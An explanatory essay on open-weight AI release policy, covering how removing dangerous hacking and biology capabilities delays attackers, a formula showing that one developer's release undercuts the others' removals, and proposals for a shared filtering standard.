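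The same model can find software flaws for attackers or for the people who repair them, and one patch can protect millions of users. If companies could test and install patches within days, wide access to a strong model might well favour defence. At present, most patches take weeks or longer to test and install, some systems may never receive them, and an attacker needs only one flaw that is still open. Delaying attackers' access to such a model by even a few months is valuable, as long as defenders can use a similar one in that time.

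In biology, publishing a model helps attackers immediately, but defenders still have to build vaccine factories and stockpile masks. Scientists could use the model to design treatments, but a closed service for trusted laboratories would provide much of that benefit. The case for leaving dangerous knowledge out of open weights is therefore stronger in biology than in hacking, and the delay has to last longer.

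Tse and colleagues take society's defences into account when deciding whether a model should be released. They recommend judging whether the dangers of publishing it, given its abilities, its likely misusers and the settings it will run in, exceed what society can absorb at the time. If defences improve, a model that is too dangerous to publish this year could therefore be acceptable in three years, even with the same weights.

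This suggests that developers could time staged releases better by tying each stage to defenders' progress. Z.AI based GLM-5.3's stages on its own evaluations and preparations. A developer could, for example, publish a model's weights only after maintainers have repaired an agreed share of the serious flaws the model found. If repairs stalled, the developer would delay the release and have a reason to help pay for them. But waiting achieves little if another developer publishes an equally capable model first.

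### How one release undercuts the others

An attacker needs only one suitable model, so a capability becomes available on the earliest date that any developer's release allows:

T_w = min (Rᵢ + Hᵢ), over all developers i.

Rᵢ is the date when developer i publishes a capable model, and Hᵢ is how long the developer's removal of dangerous capabilities lasts. If a developer removes nothing, Hᵢ is zero.

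Suppose three developers publish equally capable models in months 0, 4 and 7, and each could apply a removal that lasts 24 months. If all three do, attackers get the dangerous capability in month 24. If the third developer doesn't, they get it 17 months earlier, in month 7, even though the other two removed it. If the second doesn't, they get it in month 4. A removal that lasted 48 months would not help in either of the last two cases. A developer acting alone can delay attackers at most until another developer publishes an equally capable model with the capability left in.

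Near-universal participation is not enough either. If ten developers each had a 90 percent chance of taking part and decided independently, the chance that all ten took part would be only 35 percent.

Releasing an unfiltered model may also make it easier to restore the removed knowledge in filtered models, even stronger ones. The unfiltered model still has that knowledge, so it can be used to produce good training text on the subject.

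Each developer has a reason to leave the removal of dangerous capabilities to others. It bears the whole burden of removing them from its own models, while everyone shares the benefit, and a rival that removes nothing may attract customers who want the missing ability. Özcan and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem in testing. Within weeks of OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. They may have judged their models safe, but without a shared standard, outsiders had to trust that judgment.

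Özcan and colleagues propose a common standard for release. The standard would help most where removal is cheap, as it was with the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance*. A leading developer could share a filter like that privately with its rivals, and governments could require developers to use it before releasing weights. Developers in a country without that requirement could still skip the filter, but they would gain very little commercially by doing so.

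To remove hacking ability from their models, developers would have to give up some of the programming skill that customers pay for. Moonshot accepted a modest loss of that skill. Until most other leading developers do the same, defenders of computer systems would be wise to plan for a buffer of only a few months.
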